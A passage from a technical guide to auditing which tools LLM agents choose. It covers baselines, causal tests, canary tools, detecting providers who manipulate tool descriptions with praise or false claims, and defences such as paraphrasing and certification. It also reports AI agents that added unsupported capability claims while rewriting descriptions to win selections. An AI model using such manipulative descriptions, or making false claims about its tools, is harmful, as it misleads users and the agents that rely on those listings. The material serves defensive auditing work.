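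Repeating the same requests weakens this bound too. If 500 runs are worth only 147 independent ones, zero picks rule out only rates above about 2%, rather than 0.6%. Using more distinct requests matters especially here, because a rare pick may come from a type of request that the test doesn't include.

Kaur also shows that a clean result provides little evidence about the rate of very rare events. Her example is a set of 520 safety prompts, but the calculation is the same for tool calls. Finding no cases in 520 trials lowers the odds of a 1% rate against a 0.5% rate by a factor of about 14, but lowers the odds of a 0.1% rate against a 0.05% rate by a factor of only 1.3. If an operator needs to be sure that the agent almost never calls a tool, removing the tool from the list is more practical than running tens of thousands of tests.

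### Is an equal split the right comparison?

Blankenstein and colleagues' score counts any departure from an equal split, even when the favoured tool is more useful. But when equivalent tools differ in quality, an equal split sends many users to worse services. If service A fails on 1% of requests and the other four each fail on 5%, an agent that always picks A serves its users best. That agent would get the highest possible tool score, 0.8, while an agent that chose at random would score close to 0.

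They give three arguments for the equal split. First, they argue that tools with identical functions should get equal usage and revenue. Second, an even spread keeps a slow or unreliable service from getting most of the calls just because of how its description is worded. Third, it makes an agent harder to manipulate through false descriptions. The first argument is about fairness to providers, and users have no obvious reason to accept it if one service is better. The second and third are more persuasive because a model usually sees only the metadata. If no description mentions failure rates, an agent that favours the most reliable service has either learned its reputation in training or chosen it by chance.

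The objection does not apply to the position score. When the list rotates, a tool's position is unrelated to its quality, so an agent that always picked the best service would choose every position equally often. The equal split is also the right comparison when the tools are identical by construction, as in the tests by Li and colleagues and in *Advertising to Agents*. Price or accuracy cannot justify a 72-point preference for the first of two identical listings. In production, though, a search component may list the most relevant tools first, and a preference for the top of the list could then be reasonable.

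When real services differ in quality, an auditor can use other models' choices as the baseline instead of an equal split. Catal and colleagues tested ten models linked to companies such as Google and Amazon on 20 kinds of programming task, each of which could use services from several providers. They compared how often each model chose its own company's services with how often three unaffiliated models chose them. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose Google's services more often than the unaffiliated models did, by 18.8 percentage points when it wrote code directly and by 39.2 points when it worked as an agent.

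This comparison accounts for the possibility that Google's service is just the popular or sensible choice for a task, but Catal and colleagues note that it can't fully remove differences in popularity and maturity between services. It also misses any bias that the models share. This could be a large omission, since Blankenstein and colleagues found that most of the models they tested favoured the same tools.

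A third option is to estimate how much the agent values price and quality and see what is left over. In *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026), a simulated shopping agent gives each product a utility of

$$U_i = 0.15\,q_i - 0.30\,p_i + B_i$$

where $q_i$ is quality, $p_i$ is price and $B_i$ is the effect of irrelevant features such as position. The softmax formula then turns these utilities into probabilities of choosing each product. A "Top Pick" badge adds 1.2 to $B_i$, so it is worth as much to the agent as a price cut of four units. The paper sets these weights itself, based partly on earlier experiments. An auditor could estimate them for a real agent by randomly varying the price, accuracy and position in the tool listings. The result would express a bias as the extra price the agent is willing to have its users pay. This works only for qualities that the listings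 mention.

The operator can also set the target directly. Suppose the operator measures the accuracy and cost of the five weather services and decides they should get 40%, 20%, 20%, 10% and 10% of the calls. The counts of 34, 22, 18, 15 and 11 are then 0.08 away from the target, about what chance alone would produce in 100 independent runs, and the chi-square p-value rises to 0.42. But if the fifth service is unfit for use and the other four should get 25% each, the distance is 0.20. The operator has to fix the target before seeing the counts, because otherwise they could easily choose one that makes the agent look fair.

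Sending every call to the best service can overload it. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) simulated a freight market in which agents with the same preferences all chose the same carrier on the first day, exceeding its capacity. When the agents were told each carrier's capacity, their choices became less concentrated and the shippers' gains doubled. Software services can also slow down or refuse requests under heavy load, so an operator may want to spread calls across several services even when one is better than the rest.

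## Finding the cause of a skew

Once a test shows that an agent favours weather service B, the auditor can look for the cause by changing one part of the agent's input at a time and resending the same requests. Comparing the five services without changing them is less informative, because B may differ from the others in name, description and parameters at once.

| Change | Result | Likely cause |
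|---|---|---|
| Reorder the tool list | The extra calls go to whichever tool takes B's old place | List position |
| Exchange the tools' names, or replace them with random strings | The extra calls follow B's name, or disappear with it | The name, or what the model learned about it in training |
| Replace the descriptions with random text | The shares change a lot | Something in the descriptions |
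| Swap the descriptions of the most and least chosen tools | The two tools trade shares | The content or wording of those descriptions |
| Change the system prompt | B's lead shrinks or passes to another tool | The developer's instructions |
| Clear the conversation history | B's lead disappears on later requests | Earlier calls or results |

If B keeps its lead through all of these changes, its parameters may be the cause. There may also be two causes, each sufficient to produce the lead. For example, if B's name and its description are each enough to get B chosen, changing only one has no visible effect, so the auditor has to change both together.

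Everything else should stay the same, including the requests, the decoding settings and the model version. The auditor should also test the unchanged agent twice to see how much its shares vary by chance. With five tools and 500 independent runs per test, the total variation distance between the two tests can average about 0.05. This is higher than the noise floor of 0.036 for a single test against an equal split, because both sets of shares contain noise.

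In a long task, tool results can vary between runs, adding a second difference besides the one being tested. *AgentCheck*, a tool for testing how agents handle faulty results, records every tool's response and replays it for as long as the agent makes the same calls.

It makes sense to reorder the list first and keep rotating it in the later tests, so that position doesn't distort them. Li and colleagues also estimate the effects of position and metadata together, with a *conditional logit* model:

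$$P(i) = \frac{\exp(\beta \cdot x_i + \gamma_{k(i)})}{\sum_j \exp(\beta \cdot x_j + \gamma_{k(j)})}$$

Here $x_i$ describes the metadata of tool $i$, $k(i)$ is its place in the list, and $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are the effects to estimate. If $\gamma$ is 0.7 higher for first place than for second, a tool listed first gets about twice as many calls as an identical tool listed second.

The model may have taken the other tools into account even if reordering them makes no difference. *Looking Is Not Picking* (2026) examined cases in which models picked the wrong tool, and measured attention, which is roughly how much the model draws on each part of its input. The correct tool's definition received the most attention in 80% of these cases, and moving or repeating it in the prompt corrected at most 23% of the errors.

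### Changing names and descriptions

Blankenstein and colleagues tried eight changes to the metadata on Gemini 2.5 Flash and several of them on GPT-3.5. They measured the total variation distance between the selection shares before and after each change. For Gemini, scrambling all the metadata had the largest effect. Scrambling the tool and parameter descriptions moved 0.450 of the selection share, scrambling only the most popular tool's description moved 0.419, and swapping the descriptions of the most and least popular tools moved 0.338. Changing only names had smaller and less consistent effects. The pattern was similar for GPT-3.5, but its shares moved less on average.

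These shifts are far larger than chance would produce, but a model has good reason to avoid a tool with a garbled description, so its reaction doesn't show that the original description caused the original preference. Scrambling every tool's description and parameters didn't even out Gemini's choices either. Their distance from an equal split was about 0.42 to 0.43, whether or not the researchers also scrambled the names, compared with 0.365 in the main experiment. Models may also prefer some random strings to others, so an auditor who scrambles names should generate new strings for each request.

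The swap is more informative because both descriptions stay readable. Its effect varied considerably between groups of tools (mean 0.338, standard deviation 0.205). In one group, the two tools' shares switched, which is strong evidence that the descriptions caused the difference. In another, the least popular tool gained a little, and the shares of tools with unchanged descriptions also moved. In a third, the shares barely changed, so the name or parameters probably caused the skew. An auditor who finds that descriptions explain a skew among translation services therefore can't assume that they also explain one among weather services.

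Scrambling only the parameter descriptions had the least effect. But this left the structure of the parameters intact, and other studies suggest that structure matters. In *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) rewrote tool definitions without changing what an agent could do with them, for example by merging two tools or splitting one action into several calls. Across eleven models and up to 32 versions of the definitions, success rates ranged from 0% to 97%. *Do LLMs Know Tool Irrelevance?* (2026) found that models may call an irrelevant tool when its parameters happen to fit the details in the request. Neither study measured how often models chose each of several equivalent tools, but if B is the only weather service with a `city` field, the auditor should give the others the same field and see whether B's lead shrinks.

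The auditor should remove any sentence in the system prompt that seems to favour B, and also try several rewordings of the prompt. Rewording alone can change which tools a model favours, so if removing the sentence changes B's share no more than an unrelated rewording does, the sentence isn't a convincing explanation.

### How strong is the evidence for semantic similarity?

Blankenstein and colleagues say in their abstract that the strongest driver of selection is the match in meaning between the request and the tool's metadata. This would explain why descriptions matter, but the evidence for it is weak. They calculated seven features for each of their 50 services, including its age, the length of its description and the description's similarity to the requests. They compared these features with how often each model chose the service.

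Only two of the 21 correlations reported for three models have a p-value below 0.05. Both involve similarity between the requests and the service's description, with correlations of 0.33 for Gemini and 0.41 for Qwen. For GPT-4.1 mini, the correlation is 0.11 and could easily be chance. If all 21 tests were independent and none of the correlations were real, two or more p-values would still fall below 0.05 about 28% of the time. Qwen's result, with a p-value of 0.003, is the hardest to dismiss, but it narrowly misses the 0.0024 threshold of a standard correction for 21 tests.

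The 50 services also provide less information than 50 independent observations would. The shares within each group of five must add up to 100%, so a service can gain share only if others in its group lose it.

The researchers also used all seven features together to predict selection rates. The regressions they quote explain 14.3% of the variance for GPT-4.1 mini and 38.7% for ToolLLaMA. But a regression always fits some noise, and with 50 services, seven irrelevant features would explain about 14% of the variance on average. The GPT-4.1 mini result is therefore about what we would expect if none of the features mattered. The usual adjustment for this lowers ToolLLaMA's figure to about 28%, and in its regression, higher scores on one of the two similarity measures predict a lower selection rate. Random forests, a more flexible method, often predicted worse than guessing the average.

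The scrambling and swapping experiments show that descriptions can change which tool an agent chooses, but not that similarity to the request is the reason. Descriptions also differ in length, detail and the claims they make. To test similarity, an auditor could reword B's description to be less like the requests while keeping its length and claims the same. If agents still choose B as often, similarity probably isn't the cause. Blankenstein and colleagues acknowledge that none of the causes they studied fully explains the bias.

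### Preferences learned in training

A model may favour a service because it read about that service in training. To test whether this can happen, Blankenstein and colleagues further trained Qwen3-8B on about 3.5 million tokens of text about one language-identification service. Another model wrote the text as blog notes, how-to guides and similar documents that repeated the service's name and description. The trained model then chose among the same five services as before.

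The service's share rose from 0.6% to 12.2% after a third of the training and reached 12.8% by the end, an increase from 3 calls to 64 in 500 runs. Exposure in training can therefore make a model choose a neglected tool much more often, but the service still received less than the 20% an equal split would give it. The experiment covered only one service and one small model. The paper reports no comparison with a model trained on the same amount of unrelated text, so some of the increase might come from further training in general.

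An auditor usually can't see a commercial model's training data, but can ask the model which tool it would call, without giving it a tool list. *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) did this ten times for each request and counted the most common tool name. Across six models, that name accounted for between 61% and 78% of the answers on average. A generic name such as `get_weather` is little evidence of which provider the model favours. But if the model repeatedly writes B's brand name, and B loses its lead when the auditor replaces that name with an invented one, training is a likely cause.

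### Earlier choices in the conversation

An agent can also favour a tool because it has already used it. *Tool Selection Bias Amplifies in Multi-turn User–Agent Interactions* also found that an earlier choice can lead an agent to pick the wrong tool later. For example, an agent that has used a weather service for Paris might call it again when the user asks about air quality there, even though another tool has that data. *From Inertia to Objectivity* (2026) reports a similar tendency in web research, where models stuck with their earlier choices whether or not those choices were correct.

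*Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (2026) measured what happens when a familiar tool stops working. An agent handled 90 scheduling requests with three groups of equivalent tools, and only one group worked reliably at a time. The researchers changed which group was reliable after turns 15, 40 and 65 without telling the agent. At turns 40 and 65, they saved the session and continued it in several versions, including one with no change. Because the versions shared the same past, any systematic difference between them came from the change.

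The two models in the main test, MiMo-V2.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, settled into a fixed routine within a few turns of each change. DeepSeek's early choices predicted which groups it would call later, and it usually ended up sending nearly all or almost none of its calls to the group that worked. Its score is the probability that a call drawn at random from each period after a change would go to the right group. Compared with no change, the change after turn 40 lowered that score by about 0.40. The main test used only 16 starting sessions per model, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

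Reuse alone can't explain why B gets the most calls. If every conversation stays with its first tool and all conversations are equally long, each tool's share of all calls equals its share of first calls. The auditor should therefore compare the two shares. If B has 46% of first calls and 70% of all calls, either the agent keeps using B more than it does other tools or conversations that start with B are longer.

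Clearing the history removes the earlier calls but also shortens the prompt, and either change could affect the choice. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) addresses a similar problem in its tests of how stored facts about a user change a tool's inputs, by comparing biased memories with neutral ones as well as with none. For tool reuse, an auditor can compare a history containing a call to B with equally long histories containing a call to C or no call. If the agent favours whichever tool was called earlier, the earlier call is the cause.

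### Planted tools

You can also find out what an agent overlooks by adding a tool with a known flaw and seeing whether the agent picks it. Anand and Chattaraj (2026), in *Diagnosing Tool-Selection Reasoning in LLM Agents with Canary Tools*, call such tools *canary tools*. They made six kinds of canary from each of 12 ordinary tools and gave eight models 120 tasks. Each model did every task three times with no canaries, three times with the kinds chosen for that task, and three times with all six kinds, for 8,640 runs.

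The table gives the percentage of tasks in which a model called each kind of canary when the task included only the chosen kinds. The middle column is the average for six commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

| Canary and its flaw | Commercial models | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Capability mirage: exaggerates its powers | 21.6% | 19.7% |
| Prerequisite blindness: needs a login that its description omits | 9.4% | 20.9% |
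| Granularity trap: handles only one fixed case, such as one city | 2.7% | 10.6% |
| Semantic decoy: has a similar name but returns old data | 2.1% | 14.4% |
| Temporal decoy: has an outdated date or version | 0.9% | 25.5% |
| Parameter trap: requires an input the agent doesn't have | 0.8% | 24.5% |

Exaggerated claims were the only flaw that often led the commercial models to choose a canary. GPT-4.1 called canaries with such claims in 57.9% of the tasks that included them. For example, it converted miles to kilometres with a tool advertised as "research-grade". When the researchers toned down the claims, its rate fell to 49.2%, so the exaggeration explained only part of why it chose these tools. On average, canaries received 1.0% of Claude Opus 4.8's tool calls per task and 37.8% of Llama 3.1 8B's. Newer or more expensive models didn't always do better. GPT-5.2 averaged 17.8%, compared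 with 4.1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The study's design doesn't support Anand and Chattaraj's treatment of each wrong pick as a diagnosis of a particular weakness. A model might pick the semantic decoy because the decoy came first in the list or had a more appealing name, not because the model missed that the data was old. The study didn't include a harmless copy of each tool under a new name, which would show how often models pick an added tool anyway. An auditor can include one and compare how often models pick the copy and the decoy. The copy is especially useful for testing capability mirages, because a model that sees only the metadata can't know that the claims are false.

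The planted tools also need to return realistic results. In early runs, the stronger models detected obvious placeholder results and stopped working on the task, which made them appear less susceptible to canaries.

### Changing only the authority of a source

The cause may also be text that should not affect the choice, such as an old note recommending service B. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) tests for this by adding the same statement to two versions of a prompt, labelled in one as coming from a trusted, current source and in the other as coming from an untrusted, external one. The task and the statement's wording and position stay the same, so if the action changes, the cause is either the label or random variation between runs.

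The audit tested five open models on 450 tasks, each with one correct tool and two inputs to check. When the statement contradicted the correct action, changing its label from trusted to untrusted changed the model's choice in 5.4% of cases, compared with 1.7% when the statement supported the correct action. In 4.0% of the contradicting cases, the choice went from wrong to correct, and in 1.2% it went from correct to wrong. The models therefore gave untrusted statements less weight but didn't ignore them.

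In a second test, the researchers removed one piece of valid evidence and kept the misleading text. In one case, the user had authorised two bags, but an old preference was for four. Qwen3-4B correctly answered two. When the researchers deleted the authorisation, it answered four, and when they also deleted the old preference, it answered two again. This pattern appeared in 2.4% of comparisons. The test can reveal misleading text that affects the answer only when valid evidence is missing, which tests of the complete prompt would miss.

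These percentages combine choices of tools with choices of inputs, and they come from tasks designed to create conflicts, so they don't show how often this happens in deployment. The label was also only text in the prompt, and a real agent may respond differently to a note that arrives through a search or a tool result. But the method suits equivalent tools well. An auditor can put "service B is preferred" in the prompt, first as the operator's current policy and then as an old third-party note, and compare B's share of calls. The policy should raise B's share, but the old note should not.

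### Why the model's own explanation is weak evidence

An agent's explanation of why it picked B may not identify the cause. The model writes the explanation after the choice is in the conversation, so it can produce a sensible reason whatever the cause was. An auditor can check this by editing the transcript so that the agent appears to have called service D, then asking why it chose D. If the model justifies D just as readily, its explanation for B is weak evidence of the cause.

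Reasoning written before the call can influence the choice, but it may leave out what mattered. *Mind the GAP* (2026) cites work by Chen and colleagues in which models that used hints planted in their prompts mentioned them less than 20% of the time. A model influenced by list position might likewise explain its choice only in terms of forecast accuracy. In *Project Ariadne* (2026), researchers forced an agent to start its reasoning from a false premise about climate change, and it still reached nearly the same answer as before. The question had a well-known factual answer, so reasoning may matter more in a close choice between tools.

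An explanation is also just one sample of text, and a second run may give a different reason for the same choice. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns against treating a single run as definitive and notes that asking for an explanation can make a model's answers less accurate. Explanations are still a good source of hypotheses. If an agent says it chose B for its coverage of European cities, the auditor can remove that claim from B's description and see whether B's share of the choices falls.

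### A worked diagnosis

Suppose an operator's log shows that service B gets 62% of weather calls, although all five services cover the same cities equally well. The search component returned all five services every time, and the model proposed the calls to B, so neither the search nor a fallback rule is responsible. B's share is still 61% when only the first weather call in each conversation is counted, so reuse isn't creating its lead.

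The auditor collects 400 different requests and sends each request once to every version of the agent below. B is first in the production list. Each later test rotates the list and makes one further change.

| Version | B's share | E's share |
|---|---|---|
| Production settings | 61% | 3% |
| List rotated | 46% | 6% |
| Random names for all tools | 44% | 7% |
| Reworded system prompt | 47% | 5% |
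| Descriptions of B and E swapped | 11% | 41% |
| "Worldwide coverage" removed from B's description | 24% | 11% |
| "Worldwide coverage" moved from B's description to E's | 19% | 35% |

With 400 runs per version, differences of less than about seven points near 46% could be chance, so there is no evidence that the names or the system prompt matter. Rotating the list lowers B's share by 15 points, which is the effect of being first. The swap shows that most of the remaining lead comes from the description, and the last two tests trace this to the phrase about worldwide coverage, which all five services have but only B's description mentions.

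## Detecting deliberate manipulation of tool descriptions

In the last example, service B gained calls because its provider mentioned worldwide coverage and its four rivals did not. The statement was true, but a false one might have worked as well. Providers write their own listings and earn money when agents pick their tools, and the model can't check a description against the tool before choosing. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) doubt that making models less sensitive to wording would solve this, because nothing ensures that a description matches what the tool does.

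### How much an edited description can gain

Faghih and colleagues gave models two copies of the same tool, one with its original description and one with an edited description, and tested the copies in both orders. When they combined several edits, GPT-4.1 correctly called the edited copy in 75.6% of 516 tests and the original in 6.2%, a ratio of about 12 to 1. For Qwen2.5-7B, the ratio was about 11 to 1. GPT-4.1 still solved 80.6% of the tests, compared with 81.0% when the two descriptions were identical, so an operator who monitored only accuracy would not have detected the manipulation.

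The same edit to a tool's description can affect models differently. One kind of edit increased a tool's use by 9% to 44% with GPT-4.1, but by at most 6% with Qwen2.5-7B. An auditor therefore has to test a suspicious description on the model that the operator uses.

Sneh and colleagues had each of six models repeatedly revise a tool's name and description. The same model acted as the agent, choosing between that tool and four equivalent ones. The revised tools' average share of selections rose from about 20% to between 34% (Llama 3.1) and 82% (DeepSeek). These figures are slightly inflated because they use the best of up to ten versions of each tool, each tested on 100 requests. If all ten versions were equally good and the runs were independent, the best would average about 26% by chance. But a short, fixed promotional text, which involved no such selection, did better than the tailored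 descriptions on five of the six models.

More recent models are also susceptible. In *Advertising to Agents*, praise with no checkable content raised a tool's share by 44 percentage points with GPT-5.4-nano and 43 with GPT-5.4-mini. *Spoofing the Toolbox* (Dai, Sun and Tao, 2026) reports that malicious tools disguised as harmless ones succeeded 83.23% of the time on average and 92.13% of the time on the most susceptible model, while security scanners flagged at most 4.25% of their descriptions.

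### Testing an edit

Scanning descriptions for suspicious text is cheap, but it misses some manipulation and flags some honest listings. *Think Twice Before You Act* (2026) discusses scanners that remove any tool whose description refers to another tool. A description can influence the choice without such a reference, and many references are legitimate, as when one tool handles the second step of a login. It is more reliable to measure what an edit does to the agent's choices:

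1. Save every version of each tool's name, description and parameters, with its date. The hashes in the log then show which version the model saw.
2. When a hash changes, send the same requests to the agent with the old version and with the new one, keeping everything else fixed. Last month's production shares are a poor substitute for the old version, because the requests, the rival listings or the model may have changed since.
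3. Rewrite the descriptions of all the tools in one neutral style, keeping every factual claim, and send the requests again.
4. Calculate the total variation distance between the shares before and after the rewrite.
5. Have a person read the descriptions of the tools whose shares moved most and check their claims.

Suppose weather service C edits its description. The auditor sends 400 different requests to each version of the agent and rotates the tool list.

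| Descriptions | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C's old version | 21% | 22% | 20% | 19% | 18% |
| C's new version | 15% | 16% | 45% | 12% | 12% |
| C's new version, all five rewritten neutrally | 20% | 21% | 22% | 19% | 18% |
| C's old version, all five rewritten neutrally | 21% | 20% | 21% | 19% | 19% |

The edit raised C's share by 25 points, with a margin of error of about 6. The neutral rewrite moved 23% of all calls and returned C to about its old share. Rewriting can shift shares by itself, so the last row is a control that applies the rewrite to the old version of C, which got about the same share with and without it. C's gain therefore came from something in the new description that the rewrite removed. If the reviewer finds that the rewrite removed only praise, the edit increased C's calls without adding any information useful to the agent.

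If C had instead added a factual claim, such as that it updates its forecasts every ten minutes, a faithful rewrite would keep the claim and C's share might stay near 45%. The extra calls would be justified only if the claim were true. A faithful rewrite preserves false claims too, so the reviewer would have to run the tool to check how often it really updates. If a rewrite drops a true claim, an honest provider's share falls and its edited description looks like empty promotion. The reviewer should therefore check that both texts make the same factual claims before interpreting the shares.

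A tool's name can affect the agent's choice even when the descriptions are neutral. Sneh and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B chose a tool whose name ended in "1" over an identical one ending in "2" in 72.6% of trials, averaged over both orders. To check for this, the auditor can repeat the run with random names for all the tools. The auditor should also send the requests through the agent's search component at least once, because an edit can get a tool more calls by putting it on more shortlists.

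Small increases in a tool's selection rate are much harder to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 25%, the auditor needs about 1,100 independent runs per version. Several successive edits could each raise the rate too little to notice, so the auditor should compare a new version with the oldest approved one as well as the one it replaced.

### Paraphrasing and perplexity filtering

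An operator can also use neutral rewriting as a permanent defence. Sneh and colleagues tested this by having each agent's own model paraphrase the tool descriptions objectively before choosing. The table shows the average share of selections that went to the promoted tool, which would be 20% under an even split.

| Model | Original description | Tailored description | Tailored, paraphrased | Fixed promotional text | Fixed text, paraphrased |
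|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat | 20% | 82% | 49% | 69% | 30% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 19% | 74% | 63% | 76% | 38% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 20% | 51% | 33% | 89% | 23% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 19% | 49% | 30% | 56% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20% | 46% | 34% | 61% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20% | 34% | 27% | 38% | 20% |

Paraphrasing removed 68% to 97% of the gain from the fixed text but only 19% to 62% of the gain from the tailored descriptions. When the researchers tailored the descriptions to agents that already used paraphrasing, the shares ranged from 34% to 68%. So a tool that keeps a high share under neutral wording may still have a manipulative description. The tools also kept their names, which could account for some of the remaining gain.

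Sneh and colleagues didn't measure how much paraphrasing harms honest providers. It could delete the mention of a real advantage. If service D is the only one with marine forecasts and the paraphrase calls it "a weather service", D loses calls from sailors and the sailors get worse answers. An operator can test for this by comparing how often the agent picks a tool before and after paraphrasing, using requests that only that tool can handle. Paraphrasing moved the selection shares closer to an even split for 88% of tools with DeepSeek but for only 42% with Llama 3.1.

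Removing praise from tool descriptions may by itself help honest providers. *Advertising to Agents* tested requests that one of two tools couldn't handle because a numeric limit was too low, such as a maximum of 3 recipients for an email to 120 people. When the listings gave the limits in structured fields, removing the sales text beside them raised correct picks by about 13 points for both models. The analysis was exploratory and covered only a few applications.

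*Perplexity* measures how unpredictable a text is to a reference language model. If that model gives the $i$-th of $n$ tokens a probability of $p_i$, the perplexity is

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i\right)$$

A perplexity of 20 means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Perplexity filters were designed to catch attacks that contain gibberish, which has a very high perplexity.

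The filter failed on tool descriptions because the manipulative ones were fluent. When Sneh and colleagues scored them with GPT-2, their perplexity was slightly lower on average than the originals', and the two ranges overlapped almost completely. A filter that rejected low scores would penalise providers for writing normal prose. The manipulative descriptions were also much longer, and the two groups separated fairly well on a plot of length against perplexity. The researchers didn't build a classifier from this, and they point out that a stronger one would essentially detect AI-written text. Many honest providers presumably use a model to write their listings too.

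Even a fairly accurate filter would mostly flag honest providers if manipulation is rare. Suppose 200 of 10,000 listings are manipulative, and a filter catches 90% of the manipulative listings but wrongly flags 10% of the honest ones. It would flag 180 manipulative listings and 980 honest ones. A platform could use such a filter to decide which listings to test first, but not to remove listings automatically.

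### Certifying an agent against changed tool lists

*Statistical certification* estimates how well an agent would cope with a defined class of changes to its tool list, including changes that nobody has made yet. In *Quantifying Distributional Robustness of Agentic Tool-Selection*, Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh (2025) add misleading listings to a catalogue and record which tool the agent picks. A trial can last ten rounds, and the misleading listings change between rounds in response to the agent's last pick. The agent passes if it chooses, in every round, a tool that can do the job.

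Each trial is a pass or a fail, so a standard formula gives a limit on the true pass rate. If the agent passes $s$ of $n$ independent trials, the 95% upper bound $p_u$ is the solution to

$$\sum_{i=0}^{s}\binom{n}{i}p_u^i(1-p_u)^{n-i}=0.05$$

If an agent passes 30 of 200 trials, the upper bound on its true pass rate is about 20%. If the true rate were higher than that, the agent would pass 30 or fewer trials less than 5% of the time.

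Yeon and colleagues tested four open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. With the original catalogue, the lower bounds on their success rates were between 0.69 and 0.75. After ten rounds of the most damaging changes, the upper bound was about 0.20. This comparison exaggerates the damage, because it's harder to choose correctly ten times than once. An agent that was right in 85% of rounds, independently, would pass all ten about 20% of the time. The result after a single round is a fairer measure. For Llama 3.1 8B, the upper bound after one round was 0.50, compared with 0.81 with no added listings.

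The damage occurred both in the search and in the model's choice. Near-duplicate listings pushed the suitable tool off the shortlist in 21% of trials after one round and 89% after ten. But guaranteeing a suitable tool a place on the shortlist raised the upper bound in the test of persuasive but unsuitable tools only from 0.20 to 0.43. None of five defences raised the bound above 0.50 for either of the two most damaging kinds of change. A perplexity filter raised it from 0.20 to 0.23 for the persuasive tools. A monitor that searches for suspicious phrases worked better against tools that ask for more access than they need, raising the bound from 0.65 to 0.82.

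A low upper bound is strong evidence that an agent is fragile, but a high upper bound is only weak evidence that it is robust. Showing robustness requires a high lower bound, and even that applies only to the class of changes tested. A better method of writing misleading listings could still do more damage.

Certification of this kind also can't detect favouritism among equivalent tools, because any tool that can do the job counts as a pass. An edit that moved every call from service A to service C would leave the result unchanged. An auditor could instead use each trial to test one edit that changes the wording of a tool's description but not the facts. The trial would pass if the tool's share of calls rose by less than five percentage points. Each trial would then need hundreds of runs.

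### Where honest description ends

A rise in a tool's share of selections doesn't show that its provider did anything wrong, since descriptions exist to help agents choose. *Toolflation* (Tang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) proposes two tests for factual claims. The first measures honesty by comparing a claim with the evidence its writer had. The second measures accuracy by comparing the claim with what the tool returns when run. For example, if a weather service claims to provide pollen counts but returns them for only 4 of 30 test cities, the claim is inaccurate. It is also dishonest if the writer had seen sample output without any pollen counts.

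Tang and colleagues applied these tests to simulated markets of real tools that collect data from Amazon or Instagram. They first ran all the tools to find out which questions each could answer. Then AI agents rewrote the tools' descriptions over 19 rounds, solely to get their tools picked more often. The buyers, agents running on Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, saw only the descriptions and random code names.

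All five models that wrote descriptions added claims their tools couldn't fulfil, although nobody had told them to exaggerate. When four of the models wrote the descriptions, buyers answered about as many questions as before, and in 11 of 16 markets they answered more, because longer feature lists helped them distinguish the capable tools. When Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote them, about half the claims contradicted the sample output it had seen, and the descriptions became nearly identical. Buyers then took the first-listed tool 61% to 79% of the time. Their success on the Amazon questions fell from 89% to about 30%, close to the rate expected from random choice.

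Serious misrepresentation can therefore arise without anyone planning it. An auditor can't infer from a false claim that the provider meant to deceive, but can report that the claim is false and how many calls it gained the tool. Checking claims soon after each edit is better than waiting for complaints, because in every market where success collapsed, the number of unsupported claims had become unusually high within three rewrites, and no later than the round in which success first fell.

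Praise is harder to classify because it contains nothing to check. In *Advertising to Agents*, a single superlative raised a tool's share about as much as a verifiable specification did, so agents don't seem to discount praise. The paper also explains why honest providers might add it. With GPT-5.4-nano, adding praise to one of two similar listings raised its share from 53% to 96%. Each provider is therefore better off adding praise whatever the other does, even though neither gains if both add it. A platform that lets agents read praise can hardly punish one provider for using it, but it can strip praise from every listing.

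For an auditor, manipulation means false claims or text that tells the model which tool to choose, whatever the provider intended. True statements about what a tool does don't count, even if they win it many calls. If B gains calls because only its description mentions worldwide coverage, the fair remedy is to add the same fact to the other four listings.

### Who should see the usage statistics

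An auditor needs to know how often agents chose each version of a tool, but a competitor can use the same numbers to learn which wording works. Sneh and colleagues gave the model that revised the descriptions only usage statistics, without user requests or rival listings. It still raised the average share of selections with DeepSeek to about 60%, compared with more than 80% when it had all the information. In the certification tests by Yeon and colleagues, misleading listings that adapted to the agent's picks reduced the upper bound to 0.20, while the same number of attempts without that feedback reduced it to 0.37.

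Records of how well tools work are safer to publish than counts of how often agents pick them. Faghih and colleagues suggest giving agents trustworthy information about how each tool has behaved in the past, collected by a third party or by agreement among many agents. Tang and colleagues suggest that platforms show, next to each tool's description, which data the tool has actually returned. A provider can improve such a record by improving the tool, although a new tool would start with no record.

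A platform could give auditors the full counts for every version and show each provider only its own monthly total. Providers would then learn less from each edit, but an honest provider would also take longer to notice that a rival's new description was taking its calls, so it should be able to ask for an audit. Withholding the counts can't stop manipulation completely, because a provider could still learn what works by testing descriptions on a model of its own. Sneh and colleagues found that descriptions tailored to one model often raised a tool's share with other models.

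## Checking that the provider sampled as it claims

Many operators rent their model from a *host*, a company that runs it on its own servers, and see only the text it returns. An auditor who sets the temperature to 1 normally assumes that the host applies it. If the host's software handles the decoding settings wrongly, or the host replaces the tool that the model picked, the resulting skew looks like the model's preference. Two cases from 2025 show how easily a host can make such a mistake.

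### Kimi K2 and Claude

Many hosts offer Kimi K2, a Moonshot AI model that anyone can download and run. Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) calls the model's performance "inconsistent across API vendors". *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites the company's comparison, in which some hosts' tool-calling statistics were only 61% to 72% similar to those of a reference version.

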